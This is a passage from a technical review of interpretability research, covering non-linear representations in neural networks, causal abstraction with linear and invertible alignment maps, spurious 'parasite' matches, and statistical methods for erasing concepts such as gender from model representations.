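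To check whether the search for subspaces was too weak for such small vectors, the researchers trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating, which makes it impractical to remove one symbol at a time. In these networks, with 64 units, swapping subspaces for pairs worked 95 per cent of the time and the scaled edit only 41 per cent. The search can therefore find linear subspaces in 64 units when they exist. The control is less helpful for 48 units, where no edit worked more than 24 per cent of the time and the network did not learn the task well.

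Ordinary non-linear probes also failed on the onion code. In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time and a small neural network 4 per cent. A probe designed to peel off one symbol after another recovered it 97 per cent of the time. Erasure studies that use a small neural network to measure leakage can therefore miss information that the network being studied uses.

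Whether the onion code is linear depends on the definition. For a given position and a given pair of old and new symbols, the edit adds a fixed vector, so the code is linear if "linear" means that adding a fixed vector changes the concept. It is not linear if the term means that a subspace holds the concept, so that one can read or swap it without knowing what else the representation contains. Causal experiments with subspaces assume the second meaning, and the small GRUs are a counterexample to that assumption.

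It is less clear whether large language models would learn anything similar. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have its own independent direction in 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models face the same problem because they represent far more features than they have dimensions. But they acknowledge that an onion code suits only information the network will read in order. Attention gives a transformer access to earlier words, so packing a whole sequence into one vector is less necessary.

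### Days on a circle and numbers on a helix

Pretrained language models contain curved representations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions that add a number of days to a weekday or months to a month. At the eighth layer of Mistral, the weekdays form a clear circle in a plane that the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many rarely active parts. They also patched attention and feed-forward layers, copying activations between runs that differed in the starting day or the number of days to add.

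Place the seven days evenly on a circle, with day k at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

If Monday is day 0, it lies at (1, 0), and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The day depends on the angle, which is a non-linear function of the two coordinates. Copying only the first coordinate from a Thursday run into a Monday run gives (−0.90, 0), which is exactly as close to Friday as to Thursday. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday precisely, and the experimenter never has to compute an angle. If Q is a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, the whole edit is

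$$h' = h + QQ^{\top}\left(h_{\text{Thursday}} - h_{\text{Monday}}\right)$$

with h the Monday representation.

This works as long as the plane holds nothing else that matters. Suppose the distance from the centre encoded how certain the model was about the day. Swapping the plane would then copy the certainty too, and changing only the day would require a rotation about the centre by an angle that depends on the current day. The day would be a non-linear mediator, even though the points would still be arranged around a centre. Choosing the plane also takes care, because in the plane where the activations varied most, much of the visible structure came from the number of days to add. Swapping that plane could have changed both the day and the number to add.

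*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a more elaborate curve. It proposes that language models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight coordinate that grows with the number and circular coordinates that repeat. To add two numbers, the models would then add angles, a method that the paper calls the Clock algorithm. On a dial with ten marks, 3 is at 108 degrees and 4 at 144, and the sum, 252 degrees, is the mark for 7. In coordinates, this means

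$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

so the network has to multiply coordinates, which is a non-linear operation. The result is again a pair of coordinates in a plane.

The paper used activation patching (another name for interchange intervention) to find the most influential components. According to the paper, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 of the main model build the helix for the sum, then layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read it and produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b fitted the representation of the last word better than a 27-dimensional principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The paper also found helices for the sum in the other two language models it studied, and takes this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm. That conclusion seems a little strong for the other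 two, because a model could store the sum on a helix without having computed it by adding angles.

Even if the account is right in every detail, the helix is not a non-linear mediator, because it lies in a linear subspace. Nine coordinates are enough to describe its straight line and four circles. Swapping that subspace swaps the number, provided that it doesn't overlap with the subspaces for a and b. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also finds those two subspaces at the last word.

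### Is there an example in a pretrained language model?

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no non-linear causal variable was known in a pretrained large language model, and the statement remains in a revision of their paper that cites work from 2026. None of the experiments above contradicts it. The Othello network and the GRUs are not pretrained language models, and the Othello board has a linear description anyway. Weekdays and numbers occupy linear subspaces. BERT's sentence structure comes closest to a counterexample, since non-linear probes gave better edits than linear ones, but Tucker and colleagues did not search for a subspace whose contents they could swap between runs.

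The lack of examples would be stronger evidence against non-linear features if researchers had looked harder for them. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks, and point out that all these studies assume a linear transformation can reveal the relevant variables, so they could not have found a non-linear mediator.

A convincing counterexample would need an edit that changes a language model's output as predicted where the best linear swap fails. It would also have to survive the kind of relabelling that worked for Othello, and the edit would have to fail on networks that lack the variable. This last condition is hard to meet, because even the scaled edit for GRUs worked on networks that stored their symbols linearly. The invertible non-linear maps that researchers have since used to search for variables are far more flexible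 than that edit.

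## Non-linear alignment maps and the proof that they can fit anything (2023 to 2026)

Csordás and colleagues had to guess the form of the onion code before they could edit it. Finding the right coordinates automatically, whatever their shape, would be more convenient. Researchers could already do this for flat subspaces with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. Their search succeeded even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They also proved that an unrestricted map can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers.

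### Causal abstraction and the search for a rotation

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones. The network implements the algorithm if we can match each variable to a part of the network so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always lead to the same output.

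Suppose the task is to look at four objects and answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm computes V₁ (do the first two match?) and V₂ (do the last two match?), then answers yes if V₁ equals V₂. For circle, circle, star, square, V₁ is true, V₂ is false and the answer is no. Forcing V₁ to false changes the answer to yes. If a network implements this algorithm, some part of it represents V₁. Replacing that part's value with its value from a run whose first two objects differ should also change the network's answer to yes.

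Geiger and colleagues match a network to an algorithm in two steps. The first, translation, re-expresses the activations in new coordinates without losing information. The second, grouping, assigns sets of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables. Translation is usually necessary because training spreads information over many neurons. In a network trained on the four-object task, an earlier search among groups of neurons failed to find the algorithm, but a search that first rotated a layer's activations found it.

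That second search was DAS, which Geiger and several co-authors introduced in 2023. If φ is the alignment map, h_b the representation of the base input and h_s that of the source input, the edited representation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\left[\phi(h_s)\right]_{1..k},\ \left[\phi(h_b)\right]_{k+1..d}\right)$$

The intervention takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into ordinary activations. In DAS, φ is a rotation. For example, suppose φ maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂). The base (1, 2) becomes (2.2, 0.4) and the source (−2, −1) becomes (−2, 1). Replacing the base's first new coordinate with the source's gives (−2, 0.4), and rotating back gives (−1.52, −1.36).

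The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates k for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the network finishes its run from h′, and the algorithm computes the correct answer with the same value swapped in. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's answer match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score is the IIA on held-out pairs.

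### An invertible network in place of the rotation

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. It only has to be invertible, because the later layers need ordinary activations. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which is non-linear but easy to invert. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

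F and G can be any neural networks, and neither has to be invertible. To undo the layer, one computes b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). For example, if F squares its input and G negates it, then (1, 2) becomes a′ = 1 + 4 = 5 and b′ = 2 − 5 = −3. Undoing the layer gives b = −3 + 5 = 2 and a = 5 − 4 = 1. Stacking more layers, or making F and G wider, allows more complicated maps.

A map of this kind could learn the four-point swap of x₁x₂ from data, without an experimenter who already knows what the network computes.

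### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues has five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare neuron in each layer.
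5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions whose values come from runs on actual inputs. The theorem does not cover an algorithm that multiplies numbers when the network adds them.

A small invented example shows the idea of the proof. The task is to output 1 if two input bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose one layer of the network already contains the answer, along with a tag that identifies the input. The four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce the states (0, 0.1), (1, 0.2), (1, 0.3) and (0, 0.4). Later layers output the first number and ignore the tag.

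The network has already compared the two bits by this layer, so it would be false to claim that the layer still stores the first bit as a separate variable and that later layers compare it with the second. But a map can send the four states to the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The table below shows what happens when the base is 01 and the experimenter swaps the first coordinate.

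| Source | Its first bit | Answer the algorithm predicts | Coordinates after the swap | State after mapping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 0.2) |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | (3, 2) | (0, 0.6) |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | (4, 2) | (0, 0.7) |

Only the coordinates (2, 2) belong to a real input, so only they have to map back to a particular state. The other three rows can map to any unused state. The coordinates identify both the source and the base, so the map can work as a lookup table, sending each combination to a state that produces the predicted answer. The same works for the other three bases, so the false claim gets an IIA of 100 per cent.

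The construction uses each assumption. The states must differ so that the map can tell the inputs apart, and every output must be reachable so that the table can contain the right answers. Because one can list the inputs, one can list the combinations too and fill in the table one entry at a time. Unused states always remain, since a small enough change to a state does not alter the network's top answer. The construction also requires the network to solve the task, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing.

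For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time. At each layer, it ensures that the matched neurons give the right values for the algorithm's variables and that the output is still what the algorithm predicts after the interventions so far. It also keeps the values of earlier variables in the spare neurons, where later layers can use them.

The assumptions are mild enough to make the result relevant to language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without rounding error, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. In theory, a model with many more words than dimensions may be unable to produce some of them, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their words.

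The result continues an older argument in philosophy. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program, because one can always map the object's states to the program's. A common response was to also require that the object respond correctly to interventions. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough when the mapping is unrestricted and the interventions use only values that actual inputs produce.

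But the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that gradient descent will find it or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, and they ran experiments to see whether something similar happens in practice.

### Fitting networks that cannot do the task

They first repeated the original DAS experiments on the four-object task, using a network with three layers of 16 units. Each object was a list of four numbers. With a rotation, the IIA for V₁ and V₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original work. A researcher could conclude that the network uses the two comparisons early on and has merged them by the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers of the network.

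The rotation may have missed variables that the third layer encoded non-linearly. Alternatively, the RevNet may have recomputed the two comparisons from the remaining information about the objects. IIA doesn't distinguish these explanations, and the accuracy of flexible probes has the same problem.

The experiment on untrained networks favours the second explanation. A network with random weights has learned no algorithm, yet at its first layer the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent (guessing between the two possible answers gives about 50). As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

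Even the RevNet failed to fit one hypothesis, that the network copies the first object into a variable and later computes the answer from it. The IIA stayed near 50 per cent for every type of map, although the activations did seem to encode the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity in the RevNet. A low score from a practical non-linear map therefore doesn't show that a variable is missing.

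The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. Swapping in the variable's value from a sentence whose giver is named first should change the model's answer to "Ben".

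Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, while those with 31 and 70 million did not. A non-linear map nevertheless matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes. The match was perfect on untrained models of every size, but somewhat worse on the two small models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the representations of these small models become confined to a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

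A model can fail the task and still get a high IIA because IIA counts only runs with a swap. Even if the source and base have the same value for the algorithm's variable, their new coordinates will usually differ slightly, so almost every swap moves the model to a new state, where the map can supply the right answer.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. With one or two layers, the RevNet's IIA became perfect only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end.

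### How to tell finding from fitting

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps cannot find variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as in the onion code, but allowing any map lets them match almost anything. They have no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

The most direct control is to test the map on an untrained network. If a map scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm. The eight-layer RevNet fails this control completely. Linear maps do better, although Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which DAS sometimes scored above chance on random networks.

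The untrained-network control shows that a map of that size could have created the variable found in the trained network, but it doesn't prove that the map did so. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained score would not solve the problem, because the two small Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. Their negative differences would wrongly imply that training had removed an algorithm from the untrained models.

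Another option is to test the map on inputs that differ more from its training inputs. The RevNets passed the test on ordinary held-out pairs, so that test is too easy. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA on the new names was low. The map had apparently learned how to make the model output particular names, rather than how the model represents which person is giving. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial in judging alignment maps. Geiger and colleagues also recommend judging claims about computation by how well they generalise and predict.

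A third group of remedies comes from the debate over flexible probes. Researchers there limited how much a probe could memorise, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, or used compression scores like those for IGBP. One could similarly report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. For the largest Pythia model, that map would need several layers before the model is trained but only one afterwards, a difference that can't be seen from the eight-layer map's score.

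Sutter and colleagues point out that the probing debate never settled how much complexity is acceptable. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the linear map follows the model's performance most closely in the Pythia results, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have partly learned the task.

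A non-linear map can also be simple. The onion edit is non-linear but uses only a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, whereas an eight-layer RevNet can represent a vast range of maps. A score from a narrow family of maps proposed for a specific reason should count for more than the same score from a general family, because the narrow family had fewer ways to succeed by accident.

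Geiger and colleagues ask which interventions should count. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and permitting a translation also means permitting certain operations on the network. In their example, a circuit for the four-object task computes both V₁ and the final answer directly from the objects, without ever computing V₂. But the answer is yes exactly when V₁ equals V₂, so one can work out V₂ from V₁ and the answer. An invertible translation therefore turns this circuit into the natural algorithm.

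After this translation, to force V₁ to true while leaving V₂ alone, the experimenter has to fix one part of the circuit at true and also rewire another part to compare only the last two objects. If we don't allow operations like this, the circuit doesn't implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest allowing only meaningful operations on parts of the system that serve as representations. They don't specify which operations qualify, and say that the choice depends on what one wants from an explanation.

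A poor score from a linear map may also mean that the hypothesised algorithm is wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". Using DAS to look for the final answer, they found a location in the seventh layer with an IIA of about 78 per cent. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked, rather than trying a more flexible map. In the main group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer depended only on C. The location tracked C, which had made it look like a partial encoding of the answer.

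They then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect match for it at another position in the same layer. A RevNet might well have raised the original 78 per cent to nearly 100. If so, they would have accepted the first hypothesis and missed the intermediate step.

### Non-linear entries on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) offers a common test for these methods. Entrants submit a location in a language model and a featurizer, which maps activations to new coordinates. The benchmark scores each submission with interchange interventions. The baselines range from swaps of the whole activation vector to DAS.

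Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on this benchmark. The tasks included indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities, and the models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. For indirect object identification, the private test set used names that did not appear in the public data, so a featurizer that worked only for familiar names, like the RevNets of Sutter and colleagues, should do badly there.

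One team entered the part of the competition about causal variables, with one method that used an orthogonal map and another that used a non-linear map. Both improved on DAS by about the same amount, so the result is weak support for non-linear variables. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls on such methods. Because only one team entered, the result is little evidence of how far either approach could go.

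The benchmark also includes a variable that rotations fail to find, the carry in two-digit addition. When people add 27 and 64 by hand, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions, but DAS cannot match any part of the model to the carry. This looks like a case where a more expressive map could reveal something that a rotation misses.

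### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, did find a match for the carry with a slightly more expressive linear map, but concluded that it was spurious. Their explanation applies to linear maps generally. One direction in a model may distinguish inputs by some property, while another controls the output. An alignment map can connect the two, so that a difference along the first causes movement along the second, even if the model itself never connects them. They call the result a parasite feature.

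They introduce the idea with a deliberately absurd algorithm for English, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Their example is a language model that gets grammar right, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connections to later layers. The neuron therefore cannot affect anything the model does, yet an alignment map can still use it to control the verb.

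To see how, note that swapping one coordinate with an invertible linear map always has the form

$$h' = h_b + \left(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\right) w$$

The map measures the difference between the two runs along r and adds it along w. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the unconnected gender neuron, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The second coordinate determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The subject "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" is at (1, −1), since both are singular. If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5), swapping from "woman" into "man" adds 2 × (1, 1.5) and gives (1, 2), so the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives (−1, −4), so the model outputs "is". Both results agree with the absurd algorithm.

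A rotation has less freedom, because it must read and write along the same direction. Its best option here is the diagonal between the two axes, which moves "man" to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". But if the gender neuron had values of −3 and 3, the same rotation would move "man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), making the verb plural. Rotations are therefore vulnerable when the inputs are far enough apart along the direction that distinguishes them.

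*Parasite Features* proves a theorem for each type of map. Both theorems require a direction that separates the inputs into two classes, a direction that controls the output, and classes that are far enough apart relative to the variation within them. The theorem for rotations requires a stricter version of the last condition. When the source and base are in the same class, the proofs show only that the swap leaves the output unchanged. This output matches the algorithm's if the model already gives the algorithm's answer without a swap, as it does for addition but not for the absurd grammar.

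In the experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues applied a rotation, then an invertible linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates, and then swapped one of those two. For the absurd grammar, they trained this map on 400 pairs of sentences, and it gave them strong control over the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. An ordinary rotation had a weaker but noticeable effect.

In other models, the rotation sometimes worked as well as the more expressive map. The researchers measured how much a swap increased the odds of the intended verb form relative to the original one. In the best layer of GPT-2 Medium, the odds rose by a factor of about 12 with either map. In Qwen2 1.5B, the factor was about 8 with the rotation and 17 with the more expressive map. So even standard DAS can find a feature that no one believes the model uses.

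In addition, swapping in a different carry value should change the answer by ten. If the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not, the answer should change from 91 to 81. The more expressive map could produce such changes in Llama where a rotation failed, but three further tests suggested that the map had not found the model's carry variable.

The researchers moved activations to many points in the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Problems with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For real subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

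They also removed the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This suggests that Llama doesn't need the plane to add, although other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

In the last and most persuasive test, the researchers trained the same type of map to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The maps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition uses the carry to change the answer by 7, so the success with 10 is not good evidence that the model uses the carry in the normal way.

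Testing on new inputs does not reliably expose these features. In another experiment, the researchers used the subject of a short review to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative, regardless of its adjectives. Entertainment nouns stood for "positive" and food nouns for "negative". Swaps between the two topics still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other on nouns and adjectives not used in training. A map can generalise well because the model really has both of the directions it connects, even if the model itself does not connect them.

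### Illusions and the use of linear maps

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. One direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another affects the output but normally stays inactive. Swapping activations along a diagonal between them carries information from the first into the second. They considered the result misleading because it depends on a direction that has no effect on the later layers.

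Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that this alone does not make an intervention misleading. The correct direction for swapping a real variable in an early layer can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an experimenter who rejected every such direction would reject some real variables.

*Parasite Features* treats these illusions as a special case of parasite features, which don't require an ignored or inactive direction. The model may use the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses grammatical number all the time. The objection is only that it doesn't use gender to choose a verb's number. This objection avoids the reply by Wu and colleagues when the two properties are plainly unrelated. It is harder to apply to the carry, which ought to affect the tens digit, so the case against that match depends on the three tests.

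The definition is also incomplete because it requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, a condition that Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. They offer two signs of independence, namely that the properties are unrelated in the training data and that moving along one direction does not shift the boundary along the other. They consider these signs sufficient in general, but not necessary.

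Checking whether an edited activation resembles an ordinary one would not always help. The lookup table in the proof sends the network to states that no input produces, and the check could detect this. But a parasite feature may move the activation for a singular subject to where activations for plural subjects normally lie, so the edited activation would look ordinary.

Restricting the search to linear maps therefore reduces the number of false matches but does not eliminate them. Linear maps are also easier to inspect, because a researcher can compare the direction a map reads with the direction it writes, whereas a RevNet has no single pair of directions to compare. With either kind of map, a researcher can train another map of the same kind on a deliberately wrong algorithm. If that map also succeeds, the first map's score is little evidence that the network implements the plausible algorithm.

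None of this shows that Llama lacks a variable for the carry, since, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues note, the model could still represent one non-linearly. A non-linear map would support that claim only if it made the carry change answers by 10 and failed to make it change them by 7.

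## Erasure by statistical independence (2022 to 2026)

A flexible alignment map can fit almost any algorithm, partly because it is trained to produce particular outputs. Concept erasure avoids this problem because it learns only from representations and concept labels. But INLP, KCE and IGBP each targeted one kind of probe, and other probes could often still recover the concept. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers developed methods to make the representation statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe could recover it. The latest of these methods can also make counterfactual edits.

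### From one probe to all probes

A representation z is independent of a concept c if z has the same distribution for every value of c. Nothing that a probe or a later layer computes from z can then carry information about c. LEACE makes only the class means equal, which does not guarantee independence.

Replacing every representation with zeros would achieve this, so each method also needs a way to preserve other information. The two goals conflict when the concept correlates with something worth keeping. Suppose again that 2 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are nurses. If z is independent of gender, a classifier that uses only z must label the same number in each group as nurses, say q. It makes at least |q − 2| errors on the men and |10 − q| on the women, which add up to at least 8, whichever erasure method produced z.

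### Spreading each class out

FaRM, a method from 2022, trains a small neural network to spread out the representations within each class until the classes overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, developed a successor called KRaM, which also works for concepts with continuous values. Both methods use the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors with an error of at most ε:

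$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^{\top}\right)$$

Z is a table of n vectors with d entries each. R(Z) is larger when the vectors fill more volume. For a concept with separate classes, KRaM also computes a version of R(Z) that leaves out every dot product between vectors of different classes, which measures how spread out each class is on its own. It maximises this version while penalising changes in R(Z). Without the penalty, the whole set could expand, and a curved boundary might still separate the classes. If the set shrank, different inputs would become hard to tell apart.

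The objective does not guarantee independence, even at its maximum. Suppose both classes end up at the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), where no classifier can distinguish them. Multiplying every vector in one class by −1 moves that class to (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the sign of the first coordinate reveals the concept perfectly. But dot products within the class haven't changed, and neither has R(Z), so the objective has the same value for both arrangements, although training may tend to find the first.

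### Matching the classes' distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the distributions directly. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is the distance between the two classes' average feature vectors in a kernel's feature space. If a and a′ are random members of one class, and b and b′ of the other, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a, b)]$$

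With an RBF kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier four-point example, a point has concept A if its two coordinates are equal and B if they are not. With γ = 0.25, the kernel is 1 for a point paired with itself, 0.37 for neighbouring corners and 0.14 for opposite corners. The kernel's average is 0.57 within each class and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.74 = 0.40. LEACE removes nothing, but MMD detects the difference between the classes. Deleting the second coordinate leaves each class with one point at 1 and one at −1, so MMD² falls to zero.

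Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, makes this kind of deletion. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions of the representation and deletes the rest, choosing the projection to minimise MMD². The edit is therefore linear, even though MMD² is a non-linear criterion. This keeps the method simple, but it can only delete whole directions, along with any other information they contain. Saillenfest and Lemberger also found that LEOPARD alone had trouble removing strong linear signals, so their "cascaded" version first applies a projection based on LEACE.

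On GloVe vectors, cascaded LEOPARD kept 125 of 300 dimensions, and a new neural network could then identify gender only 51.8 per cent of the time. FaRM and KRaM did about as well, at 52.7 and 53.7 per cent, but they damaged the vectors more. The correlation between word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with LEOPARD, and to 0.57 and 0.58 with the other two. On tweets, however, FaRM and KRaM hid dialect better and kept more information about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest that a linear projection has to delete too many dimensions when the encoding is non-linear.

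### HSIC and the Obliviator procedure

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a more general measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If some function of the representation has non-zero covariance with some function of the concept label, the representation and the concept are dependent. HSIC sums the squared covariances over a set of such function pairs from two kernels' feature spaces. For kernels rich enough to distinguish any two distributions, such as the RBF kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the concept are independent.

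The usual estimate from n examples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

K is the table of similarities between representations, L is the corresponding table for labels, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts averages. Here L contains 1 for two points with the same concept value and 0 otherwise. With the RBF kernel above, HSIC is 0.05 for the four points and 0 if the representation keeps only x₂. When a concept has two equally common values, as here, HSIC with this label table equals MMD² divided by 8.

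KCE's erasure was linear within one kernel's feature space. Obliviator instead trains an encoder whose output must remain uninformative after the adversary applies a kernel's feature map to it. Its loss, for output z, is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c) - \tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, x) - \tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, x_i) - \tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, y)$$

where x is the original representation, xᵢ is the encoder's current input and y is the label for a task such as predicting someone's profession. The weights τ set how much each kind of preservation matters. Without task labels, the last term drops out, which Akbari and colleagues call unsupervised erasure.

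Training one encoder to do everything in a single step did not work well. Its loss reduces many kinds of dependence to a few totals, so training can sacrifice weak but useful information to remove the concept. Akbari and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps:

1. They train a small encoder on the loss for about 25 or 30 iterations.
2. They search the kernel's feature space for functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with x, xᵢ and, if available, y, but have zero covariance with the concept. The values of the best functions become the input for the next encoder.

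Step 2 is an eigenvalue problem, so it can be solved directly. The step makes the useful information more prominent before the next encoder removes more of the concept.

### The cost in utility

Akbari and colleagues measured leakage and task accuracy after every round, which gives a curve instead of a single result. They defined leakage as the highest accuracy among ten trained classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with RBF kernels). On frozen BERT representations, Obliviator reduced leakage to about chance on all three datasets, while the best competing method left it 8 to 12 points above chance.

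The last part of the erasure was the slowest. For gender in biographies, unsupervised Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce leakage from 99.4 to 70 per cent, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60 per cent to chance, a drop of about 6 points.

To study the effect of correlated concepts, they varied the shares of happy and sad tweets written in African American English. In the 80 per cent version, 80 per cent of happy tweets and 20 per cent of sad ones were in this dialect. The table shows a classifier's percentage accuracy in predicting sentiment at different stages of the erasure.

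| African American English among happy tweets | Before erasure | Leakage at 65% | Leakage at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

With balanced data, removing dialect lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point. With the most skewed data, it lowers accuracy by almost 15 points, to not much above chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But the method learns only from that sample, where a tweet's sentiment is enough to guess its dialect correctly 80 per cent of the time, so a representation that keeps sentiment cannot be independent of dialect.

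How much profession accuracy falls when gender is erased also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels during erasure, accuracy fell only mildly for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, and less than for BERT. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. That seems right for the difference between models, but as the nurse example shows, some of the loss comes from the data and would remain for any model.

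### Leaving the concept to the decoder

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a paper from October 2026, is simpler. An encoder e turns the representation x into a code z = e(x). A decoder d then tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\| x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i)\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c)$$

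The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises dependence between the code and the concept. Because the decoder receives c separately, the encoder can leave c out of z without increasing the reconstruction error. Leaving out other information would increase the error, since the decoder can get that information only from z.

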